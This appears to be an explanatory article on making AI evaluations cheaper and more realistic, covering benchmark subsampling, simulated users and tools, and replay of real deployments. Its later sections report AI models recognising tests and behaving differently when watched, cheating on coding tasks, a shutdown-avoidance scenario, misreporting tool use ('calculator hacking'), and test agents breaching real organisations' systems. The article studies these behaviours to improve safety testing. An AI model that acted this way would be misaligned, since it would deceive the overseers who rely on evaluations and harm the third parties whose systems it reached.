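Suppose rankings based on 20 examples can be wrong by six places. If a model ranks 30th, its true rank is 24th at best, so testing stops. If a model ranks 22nd, its true rank could be 16th, so testing continues to 50 examples.

On seven models outside the original analysis, Flash-HELM gave ranks close to HELM's with up to 200 times less computing. Reductions of 100 to 200 times are possible mainly because a rough rank is good enough for a weak model. A model that may rank first has to go through every stage, so a buyer interested only in the best models would save little computing.

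### tinyBenchmarks and item response theory

Random selection ignores the fact that some questions are more informative than others. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, chose questions with item response theory, a set of statistical models that designers of school and university entrance tests have long used. In its simplest useful form, the theory gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

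P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b))),

where t is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance and a model one unit below it has a 12% chance. If a is 0.2, the chances are 55% and 45%, so the answer reveals very little about which model is better. Maia Polo and colleagues gave each model several abilities instead of one, since a model may be good at law and poor at mathematics.

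They used the results of 395 models that had already answered every question on a public Hugging Face leaderboard. They fitted the theory to the results of three quarters of these models, which gave each question a short list of numbers describing its difficulty and the abilities it requires. They then sorted the questions into 100 clusters with similar numbers and kept the question nearest the centre of each cluster as an anchor item. If a cluster contains 700 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, its anchor counts for 5% of the estimated score.

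A new model answers only the anchors. The best version of the method also estimates the model's abilities from those answers, predicts how it would do on the other questions, and combines this prediction with the weighted score. With 100 anchors, the average error on MMLU was about 2 percentage points, and the error was within 4 points for all but one of 99 test models.

For a model that gets 60% right, a random sample of 100 questions has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. That corresponds to an average error of 3.9 points, which the anchors roughly halve. A random sample would need about 380 questions to do as well. Accepting an error of 2 points therefore allows most of the reduction, from 14,000 questions to about 380, without any special method. The anchors account only for the remaining factor of about four. An error of 2 points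 is also too large for choosing between two models that are 1 point apart.

The method works only if the new model tends to succeed and fail on the same groups of questions as the old ones did. If it misses an anchor that represents 700 questions, its weighted score drops by 5 points, even if it could answer most of those questions. Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 40 models that specialise in fields such as programming, biology and finance. Anchors chosen using item response theory gave only slightly less accurate estimates, while a simpler method that clustered questions by past right and wrong answers did noticeably worse. The item response method also worked for models newer than those used to fit it. But Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors after a major change in architecture or training, or a rapid jump in ability, and recommend updating the anchors regularly.

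A new scaffold could cause the same problem. With web search, a model can look up an obscure fact it would otherwise have got wrong, but search may not help with a logic puzzle that used to be equally hard, so the two questions may no longer belong in the same cluster.

### Filtering tasks for agents

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tried a simpler method on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven of HAL's benchmarks. The evaluator runs a new agent only on tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. In item response theory, the information that a result gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero at 0% or 100%, where the task can't help rank agents.

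To test the filter on a changed scaffold, Ndzomga chose the tasks using every scaffold but one, then ranked the agents that used the remaining scaffold. To test it on later agents, Ndzomga chose the tasks from past submissions and predicted the rank of the next one, as a leaderboard would have to. The table gives Spearman's correlation with the ranking from the full benchmark. (GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing and work with files, and USACO is a set of programming contest problems.)

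| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | New scaffold | Later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Verified (small version) | 50 | 21 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | Not tested | 0.95 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 28 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

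The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes an evaluation about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if all tasks cost the same. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the saving at 2 to 3.5 times. The evidence on scaffolds is strongest for Terminal-Bench, which had 23 scaffolds, while each HAL benchmark had only two.

These correlations are somewhat inflated because the selected tasks are part of the full benchmark and both rankings use the same rollouts. An agent that got lucky on a selected task therefore moves up in both rankings. The correlations would probably be lower with a fresh run. The τ-bench figure is also less reliable because it uses HAL's original ranking, in which many of the Generalist's conversations never reached the grader.

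On Terminal-Bench, random selections of the same size did as well as the filter, with an average correlation of 0.98. The filter helped most on CORE-Bench, where it averaged 0.90 and random selection averaged 0.78, and on Online Mind2Web, where the averages were 0.92 and 0.81. It also protects against a bad random selection, the worst of which had a correlation of only 0.54 on Online Mind2Web. Choosing the hardest tasks was the worst strategy because almost every agent failed them.

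Ndzomga found that agents' results on the selected tasks predicted their full scores much less well than their ranks. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the score predictions explained 90% of the variation for a single new agent, but only 65% for agents with a new scaffold. The filter is therefore suited to placing an agent on a leaderboard, but the shop couldn't use it to find out whether its assistant can handle 80% of requests.

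The filter also needs tasks of medium difficulty and a history of results. Only four of SciCode's 65 tasks were in the required range, so Ndzomga advises against using the filter there. For other benchmarks, 5 to 10 agents have to run the full set first, or closer to 15 for stable results. The shop wants to compare only four configurations on its own tasks, so it would finish before the filter had enough data. After a large jump in ability, tasks that were of medium difficulty become easy for all agents, and the evaluator has to run the full benchmark again.

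### Why agents allow a smaller saving

The main difference is the size of the full benchmarks. tinyBenchmarks keeps 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, while Ndzomga's filter keeps between 15 and 95 tasks from agent benchmarks that had only 45 to 307.

Results on one agent task are also weak predictors of results on another. The average correlation between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across the eight benchmarks, so it is harder to find a few tasks that represent the rest. Most HAL agents tried each task only once, which adds noise to the success rates that the filter depends on. HAL also provides only 13 to 38 agents per benchmark to learn from, compared with 395 models for tinyBenchmarks. Each task that is kept still requires a long, expensive rollout.

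*EarlyEval* reduces this last cost by ending rollouts early. Its predictor can use the reference answer and records of other agents, neither of which would be available when the agent serves a real customer. An evaluator could use it together with the filter, but the results would then be subject to the errors of both methods.

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares random selection with 13 methods that choose tasks from their descriptions alone, and so need no past results, on ten agent benchmarks. One of the best methods, Category Partition, groups software tasks by features such as their project, their length and whether they include an error report. It then takes one task from each group in turn, longest first. With a fifth of the tasks, it had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running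 100 of the 500 tasks gave a score within 0.8 points of the full score and reduced the cost from $225 to $47.

That example is limited evidence. At a success rate near 70%, the score on a random 100 of the 500 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, so it would fall within 0.8 points of the full score about 15% of the time by luck. The comparison across ten benchmarks is better evidence, though no method was best on all of them. The shop could still use this approach from the first day, because it needs no results from earlier agents.

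Asgari and colleagues also tested selecting tasks to find failures rather than to estimate a score accurately. When they selected SWE-bench Verified tasks using a language model's advance ratings of difficulty, 53% of the tasks exposed a failure, compared with 27% of randomly selected ones. A developer who wants to see what a prompt change broke is therefore better off running tasks that look hard, although the success rate on those tasks would badly underestimate the agent's overall success rate.

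### More tasks or more repeats

An evaluator with a fixed budget can run many tasks once or fewer tasks several times. Suppose each task has its own probability of success. Let B be the variance of these probabilities between tasks, and W the average variance between attempts at the same task. If the evaluator draws n tasks at random from all those that matter and runs each one k times, the variance of the average score is

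B/n + W/(nk).

Repeats reduce only the second part. Suppose the shop's assistant has B = 0.16 and W = 0.08. These add up to 0.24, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result at 60% success. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

| Test | Rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, once each | 50 | 6.9 points |
| 50 tasks, eight times each | 400 | 5.8 points |
| 400 tasks, once each | 400 | 2.4 points |

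Running eight times as many rollouts of the same 50 tasks reduces the error by only about a point, and even unlimited rollouts would leave an error of 5.7 points. Perlitz and colleagues found the same pattern on HELM, which ran every example with each of three prompts. Spreading the same number of calls over more examples, with one prompt for each, gave more reliable scores.

However, if a staff member needs an hour to write a refund case and check its answer, 350 more cases would take about two months of full-time work. Repeats also help more if the shop cares only about these 50 tasks, because the variation between tasks no longer counts as error. Running each task eight times instead of once then cuts the standard error from 4.0 points to 1.4. If the shop is comparing two assistants on the same 50 tasks, the benefit of repeats falls between these two cases, because a hard task usually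 lowers both scores.

### Why consistency still requires repeats

A customer-service assistant has to handle the same kind of problem correctly again and again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the share of tasks on which a system succeeds in all of k attempts. (Pass@k, by contrast, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can test several answers and keep the best.) If a task has n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. With eight successes in ten attempts, the estimate for k = 2 is 28/45, or about 62%. The evaluator then averages these estimates over all tasks.

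GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested, had an average success rate of 61% on the retail tasks. Its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had had the same 60% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. The actual figure was much higher because the tasks differ in difficulty, and the agent solved some of them nearly every time. The same average is compatible with a wide range of results:

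| Chance of success on each task | Average over single runs | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 60% | 1.7% |
| 100% on a quarter of tasks, about 47% on the rest | 60% | 25% |
| 100% on 60% of tasks, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |

If the shop tries each task once, all three assistants score about 60%, however many tasks it adds. The shop has to repeat tasks to tell the assistants apart, since it can estimate only the sum of B and W from single runs, not how much each contributes. The third assistant is much easier to work with because the shop can learn which requests to send to an employee.

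Filtering tasks doesn't remove the need to run each one several times. Ndzomga's filter removes the tasks that agents nearly always solve, so pass^8 on the remaining tasks would underestimate pass^8 on the full set. Eight attempts at the 115 retail tasks cost about $560 at Yao and colleagues' prices of $0.38 per attempt for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. (They put one pass over the tasks at about $200, but these prices imply about $70.) The agent ran at temperature zero and the simulated customer at one, so some of the inconsistency between attempts may come from the customer.

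### Small gains in reliability over two years

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer agents score much higher on average. To test whether they have also become more reliable, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA. They used twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

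Outcome consistency here is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that an agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. Outcome consistency remained low for every model. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

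Predictability improved more, and recent models are better calibrated than earlier ones. On GAIA, however, their confidence scores are no better than those of earlier models at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the shop's assistant reported 80% confidence in every answer and was right 80% of the time, it would be well calibrated, but its confidence would not help staff decide which refunds to check. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation for every model was a financial error, such as a wrong charge or refund.

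With only five attempts per task, an agent whose results were pure coin flips would score about 0.2 for consistency instead of 0, because some tasks would come out five to nothing or four to one by chance. Rabanser and colleagues also corrected a mistake in how they calculated this measure after readers of an earlier preprint found it. They used only one scaffold per benchmark, and another might give different results.

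One objection to the study is that a capable enough agent wouldn't need a separate measure of reliability. This has some force for nearly perfect agents, at least on outcome consistency. At 60% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, but at 95% it can't fall below 0.81, because there are too few failures left for much inconsistency. The objection doesn't address how serious those remaining failures are, however. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as a person's assistant but unacceptable working alone.

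### What one evaluation costs

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives these costs for a single evaluation:

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One model, 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
| τ-bench airline | One agent, 50 tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | One agent, 45 papers | $2 to $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified (small version) | One agent, 50 repairs | $4 to $1,600 |
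| GAIA | One agent, 165 tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| The Well | One model design, 16 scientific datasets | About $2,400 |
| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning contests | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers to replicate | About $9,500 |

The four rows from τ-bench to GAIA use HAL's cost records, which Liu later found to count some model calls twice, so the true costs may be as low as half those shown. Even so, the ranges are wide mainly because models differ in price and scaffolds differ in token use. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, costs 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

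The Well shows where selecting tasks stops being useful. It evaluates a model design by training it from scratch on each of 16 scientific datasets at five learning rates (a setting that controls how fast a model changes during training), which takes 80 runs of 12 hours each. Skipping some datasets would make the result cover fewer areas of science, and no general method can recover the missing ones.

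### Sharing results, and who can afford to check them

Evaluators can avoid some of these costs by reusing one another's results. A company, a university and an auditor may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark because the first one published only an average. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* promotes Every Eval Ever, the EvalEval Coalition's shared format for evaluation records, which has tools to convert the output of common evaluation software. Ndzomga asks for a simpler format, a single file with one row for each agent and task that gives the outcome, model, scaffold and date.

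Sharing also makes the other savings possible, since tinyBenchmarks and Ndzomga's filter both need other people's results for each task. The article claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening benchmarks combined. That is doubtful, because using a result twice halves its cost and the filter alone often saves more than half. Sharing can't help with a model nobody has tested yet, and it spreads any mistakes in the data, as HAL's archives did.

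According to the article, academic groups, safety institutes and journalists testing the strongest agents now run out of money before they reach technical limits. It estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000, and that repeating HAL's experiment eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to $320,000. These sums would be minor for a company that spends $50 million or more on training a model.

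Many university groups could afford a single run to check where a new agent ranks. Ndzomga puts the median cost of testing one agent on seven HAL benchmarks at roughly $800, and the filter would cut the cost by more than half on most of those benchmarks. Measuring pass^8 with eight full runs would cost about $6,400 per agent, and several times that for the most expensive models, so outsiders will find it much harder to check a company's claim that its agent is consistent.

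## Simulated tools, simulated users and replayed conversations

Each task still takes work to make realistic, even when fewer are run. To test its assistant, the shop needs a working copy of its payment service and people to write in as customers. A language model can stand in for either, by making up the payment service's responses or by playing the customer. A company that already has users can also have a new model write the next reply in their past conversations. All three substitutes are cheap enough to run thousands of times, and researchers have checked how closely each resembles real use.

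### A language model plays the tools

Suppose the staff want to know what the assistant does when the payment service times out halfway through a refund. They could build a copy of the service that fails on demand. They could also give a language model a description of the service and have it answer each of the assistant's requests with a plausible response, such as an error message. Using a model takes little programming, and no money can move. But the model has no real database behind it, so it might report that an order arrived on Monday and, ten steps later, that the order never shipped. The assistant would then fail because of an error in the simulation.

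Ruan, Dong and colleagues applied this idea to safety testing in 2023 with ToolEmu, in which one language model played the tools and another looked for harmful actions by the agent. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* reports that human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be valid failures in the real world. ToolEmu is therefore good enough for finding problems, because a person can read each case and discard the false alarms, but its failure count is a poor basis for estimating how often an agent fails.

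Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool in which a researcher writes a short description of a scenario and an "auditor" model simulates the rest, including the user's messages, the tools and their results. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 points, such as whether the tested model deceived the user. Researchers can test an idea in minutes instead of building an environment by hand. Anthropic's first trial covered 111 scenarios and 14 models. The scores are generally useful for comparing models but rarely mean much in absolute terms, because they depend on which scenarios the researcher chose.

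Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that it does not depend on any AI developer. The UK AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tests how closely Petri's transcripts resemble real ones. Its five scenarios check whether a model cheats when it has to fix a bug but cannot pass the test honestly. A judge model compared each transcript with one from a real coding session and had to pick the real one. It picked Petri's 4.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The figure rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system messages, tool definitions and code.

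Real materials helped much less when the scenario was unusual. In one where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the figure stayed near zero with real materials alone, reached 15.0% after the researchers rewrote the scenario, and rose to 19.3% with both changes. Judge error may explain some of this, because the judge also tended to misclassify real conversations as tests when they involved harmful requests. The comparison sets were small, too, at 25 to 30 transcripts each, and one came entirely from the first author's own work.

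A transcript can look real even if the failure in it would never happen, and a failure that would happen can appear in a transcript that looks fake. ToolEmu's reviewers judged whether the failures could really happen, which is more useful to a company deciding what to fix. However, their method needs people to read the cases, whereas a judge model can compare thousands of transcripts.

### A language model plays the customer

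In τ-bench, a language model writes the customer's messages to the agent, based on a description of the customer and what they want. This simulated customer cost Yao and colleagues $0.23 per attempt. People take much longer than the model. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected a participant to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, people would need about 26 hours for one pass through τ-bench's 165 tasks, and more than 200 hours for the eight passes needed to measure pass^8.

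For *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025), in which the simulated customer also has tools, two annotators reviewed each conversation to check whether the customer followed its instructions. They separated critical errors, which make the task impossible, from harmless ones. The customer was much more reliable in the telecom tasks, where the environment tightly limits what it can do. *$\tau$-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same series, reports critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations, which would lower an agent's score by about 2 points at most.

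But a simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still not behave like a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. If the shop's simulated customers were as lenient as those that produced the 77.8% rate, its 80% would correspond to about 66% with real customers.

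The simulated customers were generally more polite than real people and gave more information at once. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. A real customer may write "I need help with a return" and leave the agent to ask for the order number. A simulated one often gives the name, email address and order number immediately, so the agent never has to show that it can ask for missing details. Other researchers had trained four models specifically to imitate people, and the agent did worse with these than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the four models' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

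Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100 that compares the simulated customer with people. Four measures compare behavior, one compares the agent's success rates, and one compares the ratings customers give afterwards. To compare success rates, they sorted tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the gap between the agent's success rate with people and with the simulated customer at each level, and averaged the gaps, weighting each level by its number of tasks.

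| Who plays the customer | Similarity of style (0–100) | Gap in success rates (points) | Overall index (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different group of people | 87.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 9.6 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index. GPT-4o wrote much less like a person, but the agent's success rates with it were about as close to the human results as those of a second group of people. If the shop only wants to estimate its success rate, it should choose the simulated customer whose success rates are closest to those with real people and largely ignore the overall index. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, so using the newest one may not help.

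Telling the model to act more like a person may not help either. Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into the instructions for GPT-5-mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behavior became more like people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two companies using different customer models could therefore report correct scores for the same agent that are nearly nine points apart.

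The researchers also had people from four countries attempt 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%, and with American participants it was 45.2%. These averages differed by only 4.8 points, but the average gap within each level was 15.1 points. On tasks that the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

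Chance may explain part of the first result. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks that looked impossible were probably just hard. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the second result, though with three tasks per level, one unusual task could have had a large effect.

The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, succeeding on 39.4% of tasks compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap between simulated and real results was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. A simulated customer that always writes the same way would not show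 the shop these differences.

Simulated customers are poor judges of how pleasant a conversation was. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher overall than people did, by 18% of the scale. People also disagreed with τ-bench's own grader. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it failed to be successes, and a third of those it passed to be failures or only partial successes. This doesn't prove the grader was wrong, because a customer who receives a refund the policy forbids will probably be satisfied. However, some tasks do have faulty answer keys. The shop should therefore measure whether the refund was correct separately from whether the customer was happy.

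Neither study shows whether tests with simulated customers rank agents in the same order as tests with people, because each used only one agent with its human participants. The ranking would stay the same if simulated customers raised every agent's score by 14 points. But it could easily change, because an agent that is good at drawing out missing details gains nothing from that skill when the customer volunteers everything. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated customers, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Even this check is limited, because the participants in both studies were acting out a script, and customers who are actually owed money may be less patient.

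### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI can avoid inventing customers because it has a large supply of real conversations. It described "production evaluations" in December 2025 and published a fuller study of the method in June 2026 under the name "deployment simulation". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how it works:

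1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Use a judge model to count how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

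With replay, evaluators don't have to write test questions or guess how users will phrase them. Replay is therefore most realistic in its tasks and users, two of the six dimensions of realism. Unlike most other evaluations, it also produces a forecast that anyone with access to the later conversations can check.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four releases in the GPT-5 series. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). If a behavior occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The results for GPT-5.4, which cover forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior, show how much the errors varied. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

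| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

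OpenAI's usual safety tests use prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests did so in 7. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, replay was right in 20 and the usual tests were right in 16.

Replay compared less well with the simple assumption that a new model will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviors, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer on 8, but this comparison favors replay because assuming no change is bound to be off by at least that factor. A developer can't know before a release which behaviors will change that much, and so can't tell which forecasts to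 trust.

The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence a little. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. Williams and colleagues registered one set before the release and a revised set afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures. Replay's advantage over the usual tests was not statistically significant in the first set (p = 0.13), was clear in the revised set (p = 0.006), and was borderline after the corrections (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues advise against treating the final figure as confirmation.

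To find the source of the errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The user messages were then the ones the model had actually received, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, no forecast would have been off by more than about a factor of 2.5. This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. OpenAI believes it has since fixed the main cause.

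Replay can also reveal misbehavior that nobody was looking for. The automated search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. However, this is only one example, and the researchers ran the search in hindsight.

### What replay leaves out

Privacy limits which conversations a company can use. OpenAI used only those from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts may therefore be less accurate for a company that uses the model to process documents. Outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI can't share the conversations with them.

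Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Across three GPT-5 models, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents. The old chats contain little agent work, so WildChat would be a poor way to test a coding agent.

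Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found misbehavior in their WildChat replies. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Such close agreement between everyday chats and Petri's invented emergencies is surprising. Both methods may measure a general tendency to behave well, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may instead reflect common faults, such as invented facts, more than the rare and dangerous behavior it was built to find. In that case, we can infer little about dangerous behavior from the agreement.

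A random sample will usually miss very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If the shop has 1,000 saved conversations, a failure must occur in about 3 of every 1,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

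The method also stops after one reply. The shop could learn whether a new model asks a sensible next question, but not whether the customer gets the right refund. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but they were trying to forecast rates of misbehavior rather than success on long tasks.

Tool calls are even harder to replay. Suppose the old assistant looked up order 1182 in March and the result was saved. If the new assistant looks up the customer's full history instead, the saved record won't contain the result, and the live database has changed since March. Williams and colleagues addressed this by having a language model simulate the tools, as in ToolEmu, but with much more information. The model was given what happened in the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and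 their results, and read-only access to outside services.

They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with coding agents. Another model had to tell the real ending of each session from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved both models' instructions over eight rounds, so a careless judge doesn't fully explain the result, though a more capable judge might still do better. Stronger evidence is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often when it replayed its own sessions with simulated tools as it had in the real sessions. Few companies will have such complete records, and the shop would have to start saving a copy of the relevant order with every conversation.

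### When a model recognises a test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Suppose the shop's assistant follows the $200 rule whenever a conversation looks like a test but sometimes breaks it otherwise. The staff would find no violations before launch and several afterwards. This matters most for tests of honesty and rule-following, because a model can behave well just for the test. Detecting a test may increase a model's effort to find the right order, but isn't enough for it to succeed.

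Models can come to recognise tests more often as training progresses. In one training run described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the rate of test recognition rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the testing organisation Apollo Research gave strong test recognition as one reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

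Replay is the most realistic of these methods because it uses conversations that really happened. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, including SWE-bench, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. These rates measure the model's ability to recognise tests when asked. Unprompted, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of the tests for scheming and in fewer than 0.02% of real or replayed conversations. The replayed conversations had originally involved GPT-5.2, and a new model continuing an older model's conversation might be more likely to notice that it is being tested.

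Invented scenarios do worse, though their designers can improve them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes adding more detailed scenarios and a second model that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they missed opportunities that had become less obvious. A drop in misbehavior after such changes can therefore reflect a less effective test rather than a safer model.

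Some scenarios will always look suspicious because the situation that tests the model is itself unlikely. Anthropic keeps the unlikely elements and tries to remove only flaws in the simulation. A newer add-on to Petri helps by running the tested model with the same scaffold and system message it would have in real use.

It is unclear how much extra realism changes what models do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in Kissane and colleagues' more realistic coding scenarios as in the original ones. It may have behaved as it would in real use, or the scenarios may not have been realistic enough to make a difference, since the judge could still pick out most of those transcripts. Anthropic's 47.3% also counts only cases where a model mentioned the test, and a model can recognise a test without saying so.

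Simulated customers write so differently from people that the assistant could also tell from their messages that it is being tested. This probably matters more for checking whether the shop's assistant respects its limits than for checking whether its refunds are accurate. Replaying real customers' messages would be a better way to check that it respects its limits.

### The danger of live systems

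Using real tools is the simplest way to make tools realistic, but Williams and colleagues rejected this for unreleased models because the test could then cause the harms it is supposed to predict, such as leaking private data or damaging a system.

Such harms happened in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cyber evaluations with misconfigured environments. Anthropic then temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. Investigating afterwards what the agents did is also difficult. Chen and colleagues point out that evaluators used other agents to search the records of the Hugging Face incident for harmful actions, and that the evaluators acknowledged this approach had limitations and biases.

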